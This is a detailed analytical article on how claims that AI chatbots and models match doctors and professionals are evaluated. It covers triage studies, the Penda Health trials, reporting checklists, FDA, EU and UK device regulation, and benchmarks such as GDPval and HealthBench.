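The format clearly matters, but these results only partly support OpenAI's objection. The objection implies that a chatbot would do better if it could answer freely, but on these four cases the models did worse. However, every free-text error was classed as option C, advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although the models usually said the same day. For suspected ketoacidosis, for example, they told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if either was high, and the two AI judges that had to convert this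 advice to a letter chose C.

The right answers are also open to dispute. The doctor who audited a sample of the responses did not think the asthma patient necessarily needed an emergency department. That audit covered only 24 responses, most of them deliberately difficult.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their 16.7% does not correct the 51.6%. ChatGPT Health had been wrong on one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic version, which made no changes to the patient's circumstances. The work by Fraile Navarro and colleagues does show that a single under-triage rate from one format is a poor guide to how dangerous a chatbot is, so OpenAI would also be unwise to quote the 16.7% as reassurance.

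The answer format is a much weaker explanation for another Mount Sinai finding. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. When a message described only the symptoms of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood results, it appeared in none. Both messages required the same kind of answer, so the format can't explain the difference. The banner appeared in only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

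Other tests of 2026 models still find under-triage, but at lower rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers asked three chatbots patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, based on 50 responses per chatbot. With so few responses, ChatGPT's true rate on these questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

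*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 emergencies that a chatbot had rated as less urgent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, but also in 95.6% of all rated answers, so a user could not have used their confidence as a warning. Every test message contained all the facts needed for the right answer, which people in a crisis are unlikely to manage.

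### The Penda Health studies in Kenya

The strongest evidence that language models help in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, where clinicians rather than patients typed the information. Its tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while a clinical officer fills in the patient's record. It shows a green, yellow or red alert, and the officer must read a red alert before continuing. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. The tool flagged his fast heart rate, and the clinician, Vyonne Njeri, listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

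*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the Nairobi county government. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one avoided per 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. GPT-4.1's reviews of the visits showed larger reductions (19% and 22%), which is a reason to be careful with studies that use AI to grade AI.

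When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians' notes are also an imperfect way to count errors, because a tool that prompts clinicians to write more will make their notes look better even if they treat patients the same way.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran the randomised trial. Most of the team came from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Kenya and British universities, and three of the authors were Penda employees. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the global health charity PATH sponsored it. This made it more independent of OpenAI than the earlier study.

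NPR reported that treatment failures fell by 23%, yet the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant (2.2% against 2.0%). The 23% comes from an odds ratio of 0.77, which Agweyu and colleagues calculated after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the assistant and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. But the confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or a slight harm.

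An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Trained staff, like the public in the Oxford experiment, failed to follow good advice, which may be one reason why better advice did not measurably improve patients' health.

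The tool cost four cents per patient, and the AI group spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. These are good results for an assistant that checks a clinician's work, but we can learn very little from them about a person consulting a chatbot alone.

### Is the gap between model and user closing?

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with the models of late 2026, so there is no direct answer. Indirect evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing in one case, when the software interviews patients well.

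Much of a diagnosis depends on that interview. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking anything misses most of this information. Newer models do ask some questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found at least one direct question in 37% of free-text answers, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

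Google's AMIE goes further by repeating its understanding to the patient for correction after it asks its questions. The 90% that Brodeur and colleagues reported for AMIE's lists of diagnoses is not comparable to the Oxford participants' 34.5%, because it measures what the AI suggested rather than what the patients concluded. The nearest Oxford equivalent is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition. The Oxford chatbots suggested only about two conditions per conversation, so AMIE's top-three score of 75% is probably a closer match than its 90%.

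The improvement on that comparison is small, and the comparison is rough because the patients and the ways of deciding the right answer differed. AMIE's patients also had real symptoms to report. A doctor watched each conversation over a video call and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), a Google study, compared two ways of using the same model with 802 American adults who were preparing for a medical appointment. Some used an agent that followed set steps, such as gathering the background and drawing up questions for the doctor, while others used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Both clinicians and participants rated the structured agent higher, so part of the gap depends on how a company designs the conversation and can shrink without a better model.

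However, the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the participants', so people could not reliably tell which conversations a clinician would consider good. This is a reason to be cautious about satisfaction scores, including the high ones that AMIE received.

The larger loss in the Oxford experiment came after the chatbot had already mentioned a right answer, and there is much less sign of progress on that problem. The newer models may even leave more for users to do at this point. In the replication of the Mount Sinai test, 60% of the free-text answers advised urgent care only if some further condition applied, such as a high ketone reading. This is sensible advice that a nurse on a telephone line might also give, but it works only if the patient understands the condition, can check it and acts on the result. Adam Rodman, a Harvard doctor who helped to lead the AMIE study,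 told Riddle that he discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies, but recommends it for preparing for an appointment or making sense of one afterwards.

Outsiders have mostly tested language models on invented patients. The largest studies with real patients are under way or just out, and they come from Google, which makes such models. Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five experimental agents that interviewed them about their symptoms, a design that can show which style of interview works best. Google has also announced a nationwide randomised trial with Included Health, an American provider of online care, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

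## Which evidence standards exposed the gap, and are they now required?

Coiera published his review of Babylon's study two days after the launch, working only from the company's paper. His objections and those that reviewers later raised against other companies can be summarized as eight standards for comparing software with doctors. Researchers and journal editors have since written most of these into checklists for medical AI studies. But the checklists mainly require researchers to state what they did, so a study can satisfy a checklist without meeting the standards. No regulator makes a company meet all eight before it tells the public that its chatbot is as good as a doctor.

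### Eight standards and what they cost

| Standard | Where its absence showed | How it came to light | Cost of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choice of cases | Babylon tested only conditions its software covered | Its own paper | Outside clinicians to write or draw the cases |
| Same exclusions for both sides | Babylon dropped public test cases its software did not cover | Its own paper | Nothing: give the score with and without them |
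| Same scoring rule | Babylon's software had three guesses at each exam case | Its own paper | Nothing: give the first-guess score too |
| Enough cases, with intervals | Babylon's exam score came from 51 cases | Its own paper | About 150 hours of doctors' time to detect a five-point gap |
| Several blinded judges | Doctorina's reviewers could see which answers were the software's | Its own paper | About 17 hours for each extra judge |
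| Realistic users | Chatbots did far worse with the public typing than alone | A new experiment at Oxford | About £2,900 in fees for 1,298 people |
| Fair comparator | Microsoft's physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them | A second test by Microsoft | Longer sessions with the doctors |
| Registered analysis plan | Doctorina's researchers chose their main measure afterwards | Their own paper | A few days of writing before the test |

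These figures are rough estimates. The 150 hours would cover the 900 ten-minute consultations that doctors would need to do in a study like Babylon's. The 17 hours is based on a judge spending two minutes on each of the 496 lists of conditions in Babylon's experiment. The £2,900 is the total paid to the Oxford participants, at £2.25 each, and excludes the researchers' time.

Most of these standards make a result less impressive, which is a likelier reason than lack of money for Babylon falling short of them. When Microsoft let its physicians use references, its system's lead shrank. At an illustrative rate of £100 an hour, 150 hours of GP time would cost £15,000, and Babylon had raised about $85 million by 2017. It almost certainly also had the first-guess scores for the exam cases, since its testers had to look at the order of the list to apply the three-guess rule.

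All eight standards concern accuracy. Finding out whether patients come to less harm takes far larger and more expensive studies.

### What the paper showed and what needed new data

Most of Babylon's flaws were visible in its own paper. In a footnote, Razzaki and colleagues listed the kinds of conditions their software did not cover, and in the acknowledgements they named the outside judge as one of the people who had helped write the cases. They also printed each doctor's score and stated the three-guess rule.

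A careful reader can find a flaw this way, but usually can't tell how much it matters. Coiera predicted that cases from outsiders, covering other diagnoses, would have led to "a much poorer performance", and Ada's 2020 comparison of apps gives some idea of how much poorer. Babylon's software had put the right condition in its top three in 29 of the 30 public cases that Babylon kept. The company's app did so in only 32.0% of Ada's vignettes, or 62% of those it answered, so unanswered cases explain only part of the gap. The gap is only a rough measure, because Ada was a competitor, the cases were different, and the app may not have been the version that Babylon tested.

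Readers could also see from the paper that GPs had played the patients, but only Bean and colleagues' experiment with 1,298 members of the public showed that this kind of substitution can hide a very large loss of accuracy.

Other problems were not in any published paper. David Watkins found dangerous advice in Babylon's live app by typing symptoms into it for three years. Reporters learned from internal slides that IBM had trained its cancer program mostly on invented patients. OpenEvidence's perfect exam score came into doubt only after a university group tested the product with the group's own set of 500 questions. Pieces Technologies advertised an error rate that outsiders still can't check.

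Publishing the methods is therefore a standard in itself, and it makes the other eight much easier to enforce. In two days, Coiera found problems that would otherwise have taken a new study to find. He also wanted Babylon to publish the diagnostic model itself, with the probabilities it used, so that others could validate it independently. However, companies deciding how much to publish will notice that Babylon's 2018 study drew more detailed criticism than a press release alone would have.

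### The reporting guidelines

Fraser, Coiera and Wong suggested guidelines for evaluating diagnostic software in their *Lancet* letter. Babylon's chief scientist welcomed the idea in the statement that Digital Health published. Several groups have since produced reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what researchers should include in a paper. Each covers a different kind of study.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to a long-established checklist for randomised trials. DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage, when clinicians first use a system on a small number of real patients. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts a checklist for prediction tools to language models. *Reporting guideline for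 Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, the most relevant of these to chatbots that advise patients. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) updates the standard checklist for diagnostic tests.

| Guideline | Published | Kind of study | Some of what researchers should report |
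|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | September 2020 | Randomised trials | The skills users need; the setting; how people handled the system's inputs and outputs |
| DECIDE-AI | May 2022 | First small-scale use with patients | How they recruited and trained users; how often users disagreed with the system and why; any changes to the software during the study |
| TRIPOD-LLM | January 2025 | Building or testing a language model for health care | The dates of the oldest and newest training and test text; how far the assessors agreed; how they compared the model with humans |
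| CHART | August 2025 | Generative chatbots that give health advice or summarise evidence | The exact version and prompts; the date and place of the queries; whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were assessing |
| STARD-AI | September 2025 | Accuracy of diagnostic AI | The intended sample size and the reason for it; confidence intervals; commercial interests |

Huo and colleagues had good reason to think chatbot studies needed a checklist. Of the 137 studies they reviewed, all published within a year of ChatGPT's release, fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. Because companies update chatbots often, nobody can repeat a study that omits these facts or even tell which version it tested.

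STARD-AI would have applied to Babylon's 2018 study, but TRIPOD-LLM and CHART would not have, because the software was not a language model or a generative chatbot. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* would have required Babylon to explain its sample size, give confidence intervals, and say whether its cases matched the mix of illnesses among the app's expected users. Each of these disclosures would have weakened the announcement. However, no item on the checklist would have stopped Babylon from comparing a three-guess score with an exam pass mark, provided it described the method.

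### Why a completed checklist proves little

Researchers can satisfy most items on these checklists by describing what they did, even if the description is unflattering. Under TRIPOD-LLM, researchers who test a model in a clinic should give the study's registration number "or state that the study was not registered". The items on registration and protocols don't apply to tests outside healthcare settings, which include most of the vignette studies behind claims that AI matches doctors. Researchers who use another company's model may also write that its training dates are unavailable, which is fair to them but leaves readers unable to judge whether the test cases were in the training data.

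In the Doctorina study, for example, Nkansah and colleagues used items from STARD-AI and TRIPOD-LLM. They reported confidence intervals and disclosed that the reviewers could see the source of each answer, that they had set no target for statistical power, and that they couldn't estimate how much their reviewers agreed. They had also kept no record of how they allocated sets of cases to the physicians. The study breaks at least three of the eight standards, and readers know this because Nkansah and colleagues reported it. The checklists helped readers judge the study but did not improve it.

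Huo and colleagues describe CHART as a reporting guideline, not a tool for judging quality, and say that no such tool yet exists for studies of chatbot health advice. CHART also excludes randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time, so researchers have to use other checklists for those.

Many researchers still leave out what the checklists ask for. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review, covered eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only one mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that details of the data and prompts were often missing. Some of these studies may predate the guideline, so the reviews are better evidence of the need for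 it than of its effect.

Journals are the only bodies that can enforce the checklists directly, because an editor can refuse a paper that does not follow them. According to EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, six journals published the CHART guideline simultaneously. But editors have no control over what a company announces before it submits a paper. Babylon released its exam score outside a journal, and the version that a journal eventually accepted did not include the exam. Microsoft's first result, a comparison with physicians who could not look anything up, was public for 16 months before *Science* published the fairer comparison.

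### Device rules in the United States

In the US, the EU and Britain, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The maker then needs evidence that the product is safe and works, and for higher-risk devices someone outside the company checks that evidence.

Under American law, some software that helps clinicians make decisions is exempt from regulation as a device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *FDA cuts red tape on clinical decision support software* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and give recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons for a recommendation and not rely mainly on the software. If a product meets all the conditions, its maker does not have to show the FDA how accurate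 it is.

The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026 as part of a move towards lighter regulation of digital health products, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not binding. It dates from 29 January and replaced a version that was three weeks old. The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. The agency was therefore asking for less evidence when journals were starting to ask for more.

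A symptom checker can't use the exemption, because its user is a patient. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as generally "device territory". But a device doesn't always face review. Under its separate policy on mobile medical apps, the FDA has long said that it does not intend to enforce device rules for software that matches symptoms with possible conditions and advises when to see a doctor.

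An American company could probably sell a tool like OpenEvidence, which gives doctors cited answers, without FDA review. If Microsoft sold MAI-DxO to hospitals as an adviser to doctors, the FDA's new leniency towards software that suggests a single diagnosis might cover it, as long as the doctors could check its reasoning. Google's AMIE would have a weaker case for an exemption because it interviews patients directly. A chatbot that prescribed treatment would also have a weaker case.

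The FDA is considering new rules for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks" (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The paper proposes to judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). This is a sensible distinction for chatbots. A program that suggests a rare disease to a specialist would score low on independence, whereas one that tells a patient at home whether chest pain needs an ambulance would score high on both.

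*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments. The Chamber, a business group, supported the two scales but warned that badly designed rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. It also asked the FDA to clarify that the framework does not apply to software outside the legal definition of a device. Groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They have a point, because few clinics could run the tests in the table above, but the Babylon case shows why a developer's own evaluation also needs outside scrutiny. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take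 On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's rules are stricter on paper. Under the regulation that took effect in 2021, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or above, so an outside certifying body has to check the maker's evidence. Software whose errors could seriously harm patients goes into a higher class. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds duties for AI in such devices from August 2027 at the earliest. But makers have to publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk class. For a typical symptom checker, the certifying body may see a study that doctors, patients and outside researchers such as Coiera cannot read.

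Britain kept the older classification, under which a company can put its own symptom checker in the lowest class, as Babylon did. Since June 2025, makers of devices in Great Britain have had to monitor their products in use more closely and report serious incidents sooner. That should help catch problems like the ones Watkins found, but only after the public starts using the product.

### General-purpose chatbots and press releases

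All three systems depend on what the maker says its product is for. A company that sells a chatbot for writing, coding and general questions can argue that it isn't selling a medical device, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A small company with a diagnostic app may therefore have to produce evidence that a far larger company doesn't, even though the larger company has far more users asking medical questions.

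Under the EU's regulation, promotional material helps to establish a product's intended purpose, and makers may not mislead people about a device's performance. In Britain, claiming that a product matches clinicians can also put it in a higher class. But these rules apply to products, so a device regulator has little basis to act when a company announces that an unreleased system has beaten doctors. Babylon's 2018 results were for a model that it had not yet released, and Microsoft's are for a research system.

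Advertising law covers more products but leaves gaps. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a health claim that lacks adequate evidence, whether or not the product is a device, as it did with the mole-checking apps. But it acts after the claim has appeared, and the two companies that settled over those apps paid less than $22,000 in total. In Britain, the advertising code requires companies to hold evidence for their factual claims, but it generally excludes press releases, and Babylon announced its 81% score in one.

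In these cases, the Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies is the closest any authority has come to requiring published methods. It applies only to that company and lasts five years.

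## How should a laboratory's claim to match human experts be read?

The companies that build the strongest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compare them with experts in many fields, including law, accounting, engineering and nursing. Nobody has to approve these comparisons before the companies publish them. Like Babylon, the companies choose the tasks, the judges and the people the model has to beat, and the details that weaken a result are often in the footnotes.

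OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has several footnotes that qualify its scores. The company reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, but notes that it ran the test with its own software, which changed two settings. Below the tables, OpenAI explains that each score is the highest the model reached at any level of reasoning effort. It says it ran the tests in a research environment or through its developer interface, so ChatGPT's answers may differ slightly. Several of the tests are internal, so outsiders can't repeat them.

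The comparison with Babylon has other limits, though. Nobody outside Babylon could use the model that produced its 2018 score, whereas developers could test GPT-5.5 a day after OpenAI announced it on 23 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

Outside testers use this access to check a laboratory's figures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on two coding benchmarks that also appear on OpenAI's launch page. On Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 56%, close to OpenAI's figure of 57.9%. On DeepSWE, it scored 68%, well below OpenAI's 74.1%. It also scored lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 72%, whereas OpenAI had put Astra slightly ahead. The two companies used different set-ups, so both may have measured correctly, but a customer should not count on the higher number. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the game-like puzzles, also ran its own test.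 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once the strongest models work out the rules, they generally need about as many moves as people do.

Outside testing is not always fully independent. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR discloses this at the top of the post, while Babylon's readers got no comparable disclosure. A laboratory's claim in 2026 deserves more initial trust than Babylon's did, because the models are much stronger and a false claim is easier to expose.

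### How OpenAI tests models against professionals

To select tasks for *GDPval*, OpenAI's main comparison between its models and people at work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose up to five of the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify which parts of each job were digital.

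Professionals in those 44 occupations, with at least four years' experience and 14 on average, then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and the professional's finished product. In one example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations. Tasks took a professional about seven hours on average, and each went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and bases its headline scores on them.

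GDPval's list of occupations contains no doctors. According to a 2026 poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, its healthcare jobs are registered nurse, nurse practitioner, health services manager, medical secretary and supervisor of administrative staff. A high GDPval score is therefore not evidence that a model can diagnose patients, though headlines about "experts" might suggest it is.

To grade a task, a specialist in the occupation sees the request and ranks two unlabelled products, one by the model and one by the professional. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the result as a win, tie or loss for the model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. In the first round, each model attempted each task three times and three specialists graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

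This procedure is much better than Babylon's, in which the main judge was one outside doctor who had helped write the cases. The blinding was imperfect, though. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that graders may have recognised some models by their style, since OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Specialists agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Disagreement like this pulls every score towards the middle, because the weaker product sometimes wins by luck. It would have overstated the models' performance when they were mostly losing, and it probably understates their lead now.

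### What counts as matching an expert

OpenAI's headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because ties count in the model's favour, a score of 50% falls short of parity, although the poster calls it the "parity line". If graders called one comparison in five a tie, two equally good professionals would each win or tie 60% of the time. A model that scored 50% would win 30% of its comparisons and lose 50%.

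In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which equalled or beat the professionals in 47.6% of tasks. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a test in which a competitor came first. However, Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote that models had done so "in just over half the tasks", which does not fit the 47.6% figure. Gizmodo reported that, according to OpenAI's study, the top models "already rival humans on real-world tasks".

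Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a detailed outside look at the tasks, called this figure a "win rate", though it includes ties. The 2026 poster gives about 74% for the top model. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.5's score is the latest win-or-tie rate OpenAI has published on its launch pages. If it comes from the same 220 tasks, and each task counts as one observation, its confidence interval runs from about 80% to 89%. That interval is easily high enough to show that graders preferred the model's work more often than the professional's, but too wide to show that GPT-5.5 did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, which scored 83.0%.

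In July, the tables in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) used a different measure, which Artificial Analysis produces from the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* explains that it gives the models a web browser and a command line, then rates them with the Elo system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version put human professionals at roughly 1,000 points and used three AI models as judges.

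GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points on that scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962. Under the standard Elo formula, those scores mean GPT-5.5 should beat the professionals about 94% of the time and Gemini about 45%. OpenAI's figures, which include ties, were 84.9% and 67.3%, so the AI judges rated the two models much further apart than OpenAI's graders did. The AI judges may be more consistent than people, or they may favor the style of certain models, and the ratings don't show which. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newer model, had 1,748 points, so it would almost never lose to a professional if the AI judges were right.

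By version 2.1, the scale no longer had a human reference point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that the scale now fixes one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 points. Ratings on this scale are useful for comparing models with each other, but they no longer directly show how a model compares with people.

### What the GDPval score supports

The 84.9% figure suggests that, given clear written instructions and the necessary files, GPT-5.5 can usually produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation that specialists like at least as much as an experienced professional's. That is a remarkable ability, and the evidence for it is far better than Babylon's evidence was for its claims.

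A GDPval result does not support the claim that GPT-5.5 can do a lawyer's or a nurse's job. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to other people, private personal information, specialised company software or unwritten knowledge. They also wrote requests that spell out everything the model needs. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

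In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI said that GDPval measures "well-specified" work. Three months later, it promoted GPT-5.6 as a model that "takes messy context" from sources such as emails and workplace chats and turns it into "expert-level" documents. The newer model may well do this, but GDPval can't show it, because the test supplies tidy context by design.

The time savings also depend heavily on the assumptions. GPT-5 finished its tasks 90 times faster than the professionals. But somebody has to check the result, which took graders 109 minutes on average, and redo the work if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimate the time needed as:

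model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

A professional needed 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%. The formula gives about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so trying GPT-5 first would have made a professional only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and the other numbers unchanged, the total falls to about 175 minutes, which would make a professional 2.3 times as fast. That speedup would still greatly change how many offices work, but it is far smaller than 90 times.

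The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more specialists to review the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The specialists most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category whose examples include a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, up to about 2% of all its work was catastrophic by this measure. The specialists did not rate the professionals' work in this way, so an employer cannot compare the two rates.

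### HealthBench

OpenAI's test for health conversations, HealthBench, uses a different method. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. For each one, physicians listed things a good answer should include or avoid, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, and gave each item a number of points. An OpenAI model then decides which items an answer satisfies, and the score is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

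The physicians' contribution is valuable because they decided what a good answer looks like. But an AI model applies their criteria, and it may misread an answer or favor answers written in its own style. The lists also reward thoroughness. OpenAI now gives "length-adjusted" scores for a newer version, HealthBench Professional, presumably because longer answers were earning extra points. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5%. These are shares of the possible points, so Astra's score does not mean that it gave good advice to 63 patients out of 100.

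For HealthBench, OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the conversations themselves, and those who worked without AI scored below the models of the time. Physicians who could start from model answers improved on those from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. The comparison without AI is less informative, because writing a long reply to a stranger's chat message is not part of most doctors' work, and a doctor would not know which items were on the scoring list. The physicians' failure to raise the scores of the April 2025 answers is better evidence that the models had become very good at this particular task.

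The survey also reports that the models were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information, and that their scores dropped by about a third when researchers looked at their worst answers instead of their average ones. An average score can therefore hide the few answers that matter most to a patient.

### Tests that the laboratory did not design

Results can change greatly when someone outside the laboratory chooses the tasks. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The researchers work mostly at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company.

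That same autumn, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% on GDPval. Both tests measured whether an AI's work was as good as a professional's, but the GDPval figure was 19 times higher. Most of that gap probably comes from the tasks, since a client's whole project is harder to complete than a well-described assignment with the files attached. A journalist who saw only one of the figures would have written a very different article depending on which one it was.

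The freelance score then rose from 2.5% to 41.3% within 13 months. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported the higher figure for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were not Anthropic's, which makes the result more convincing than an in-house test, but the company published the figure itself to promote its own model. The AI's work still falls short on most projects, but the rise shows that people were wrong to quote the 2.5% as proof that AI can't do freelance work.

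Google instead tested how consistently models get easy questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 simple prompts, in 136 groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

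GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on a single try and got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would have got 16 in a row only about 70% of the time. It did better than that because its mistakes were concentrated on a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time, so asking it again would rarely have helped. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always got wrong and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

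People did not do better on single prompts, the only part of the test where they can be compared with models. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one prompt from each group using only pen and paper, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. Nobody tested people for consistency. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, though people's errors are probably concentrated too. Google had also chosen prompts that at least one model had failed, so the test exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary questions.

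More important for expert claims, different tasks were hard for people and for models. Among the candidate prompts, people did worst on logic, which the models almost always got right. The models did worst on tasks such as counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A medical exam works as a test of people partly because we can safely assume that anyone who passes also has simpler abilities, such as counting the tablets in a photograph. We can't safely assume this of a model that passes.

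### Why a checked proof needs no comparator

Some claims about AI can avoid nearly all of these problems. According to OpenAI, an internal version of GPT-5.5 helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some kind of order is certain to appear. The proof was later verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof in Lean.

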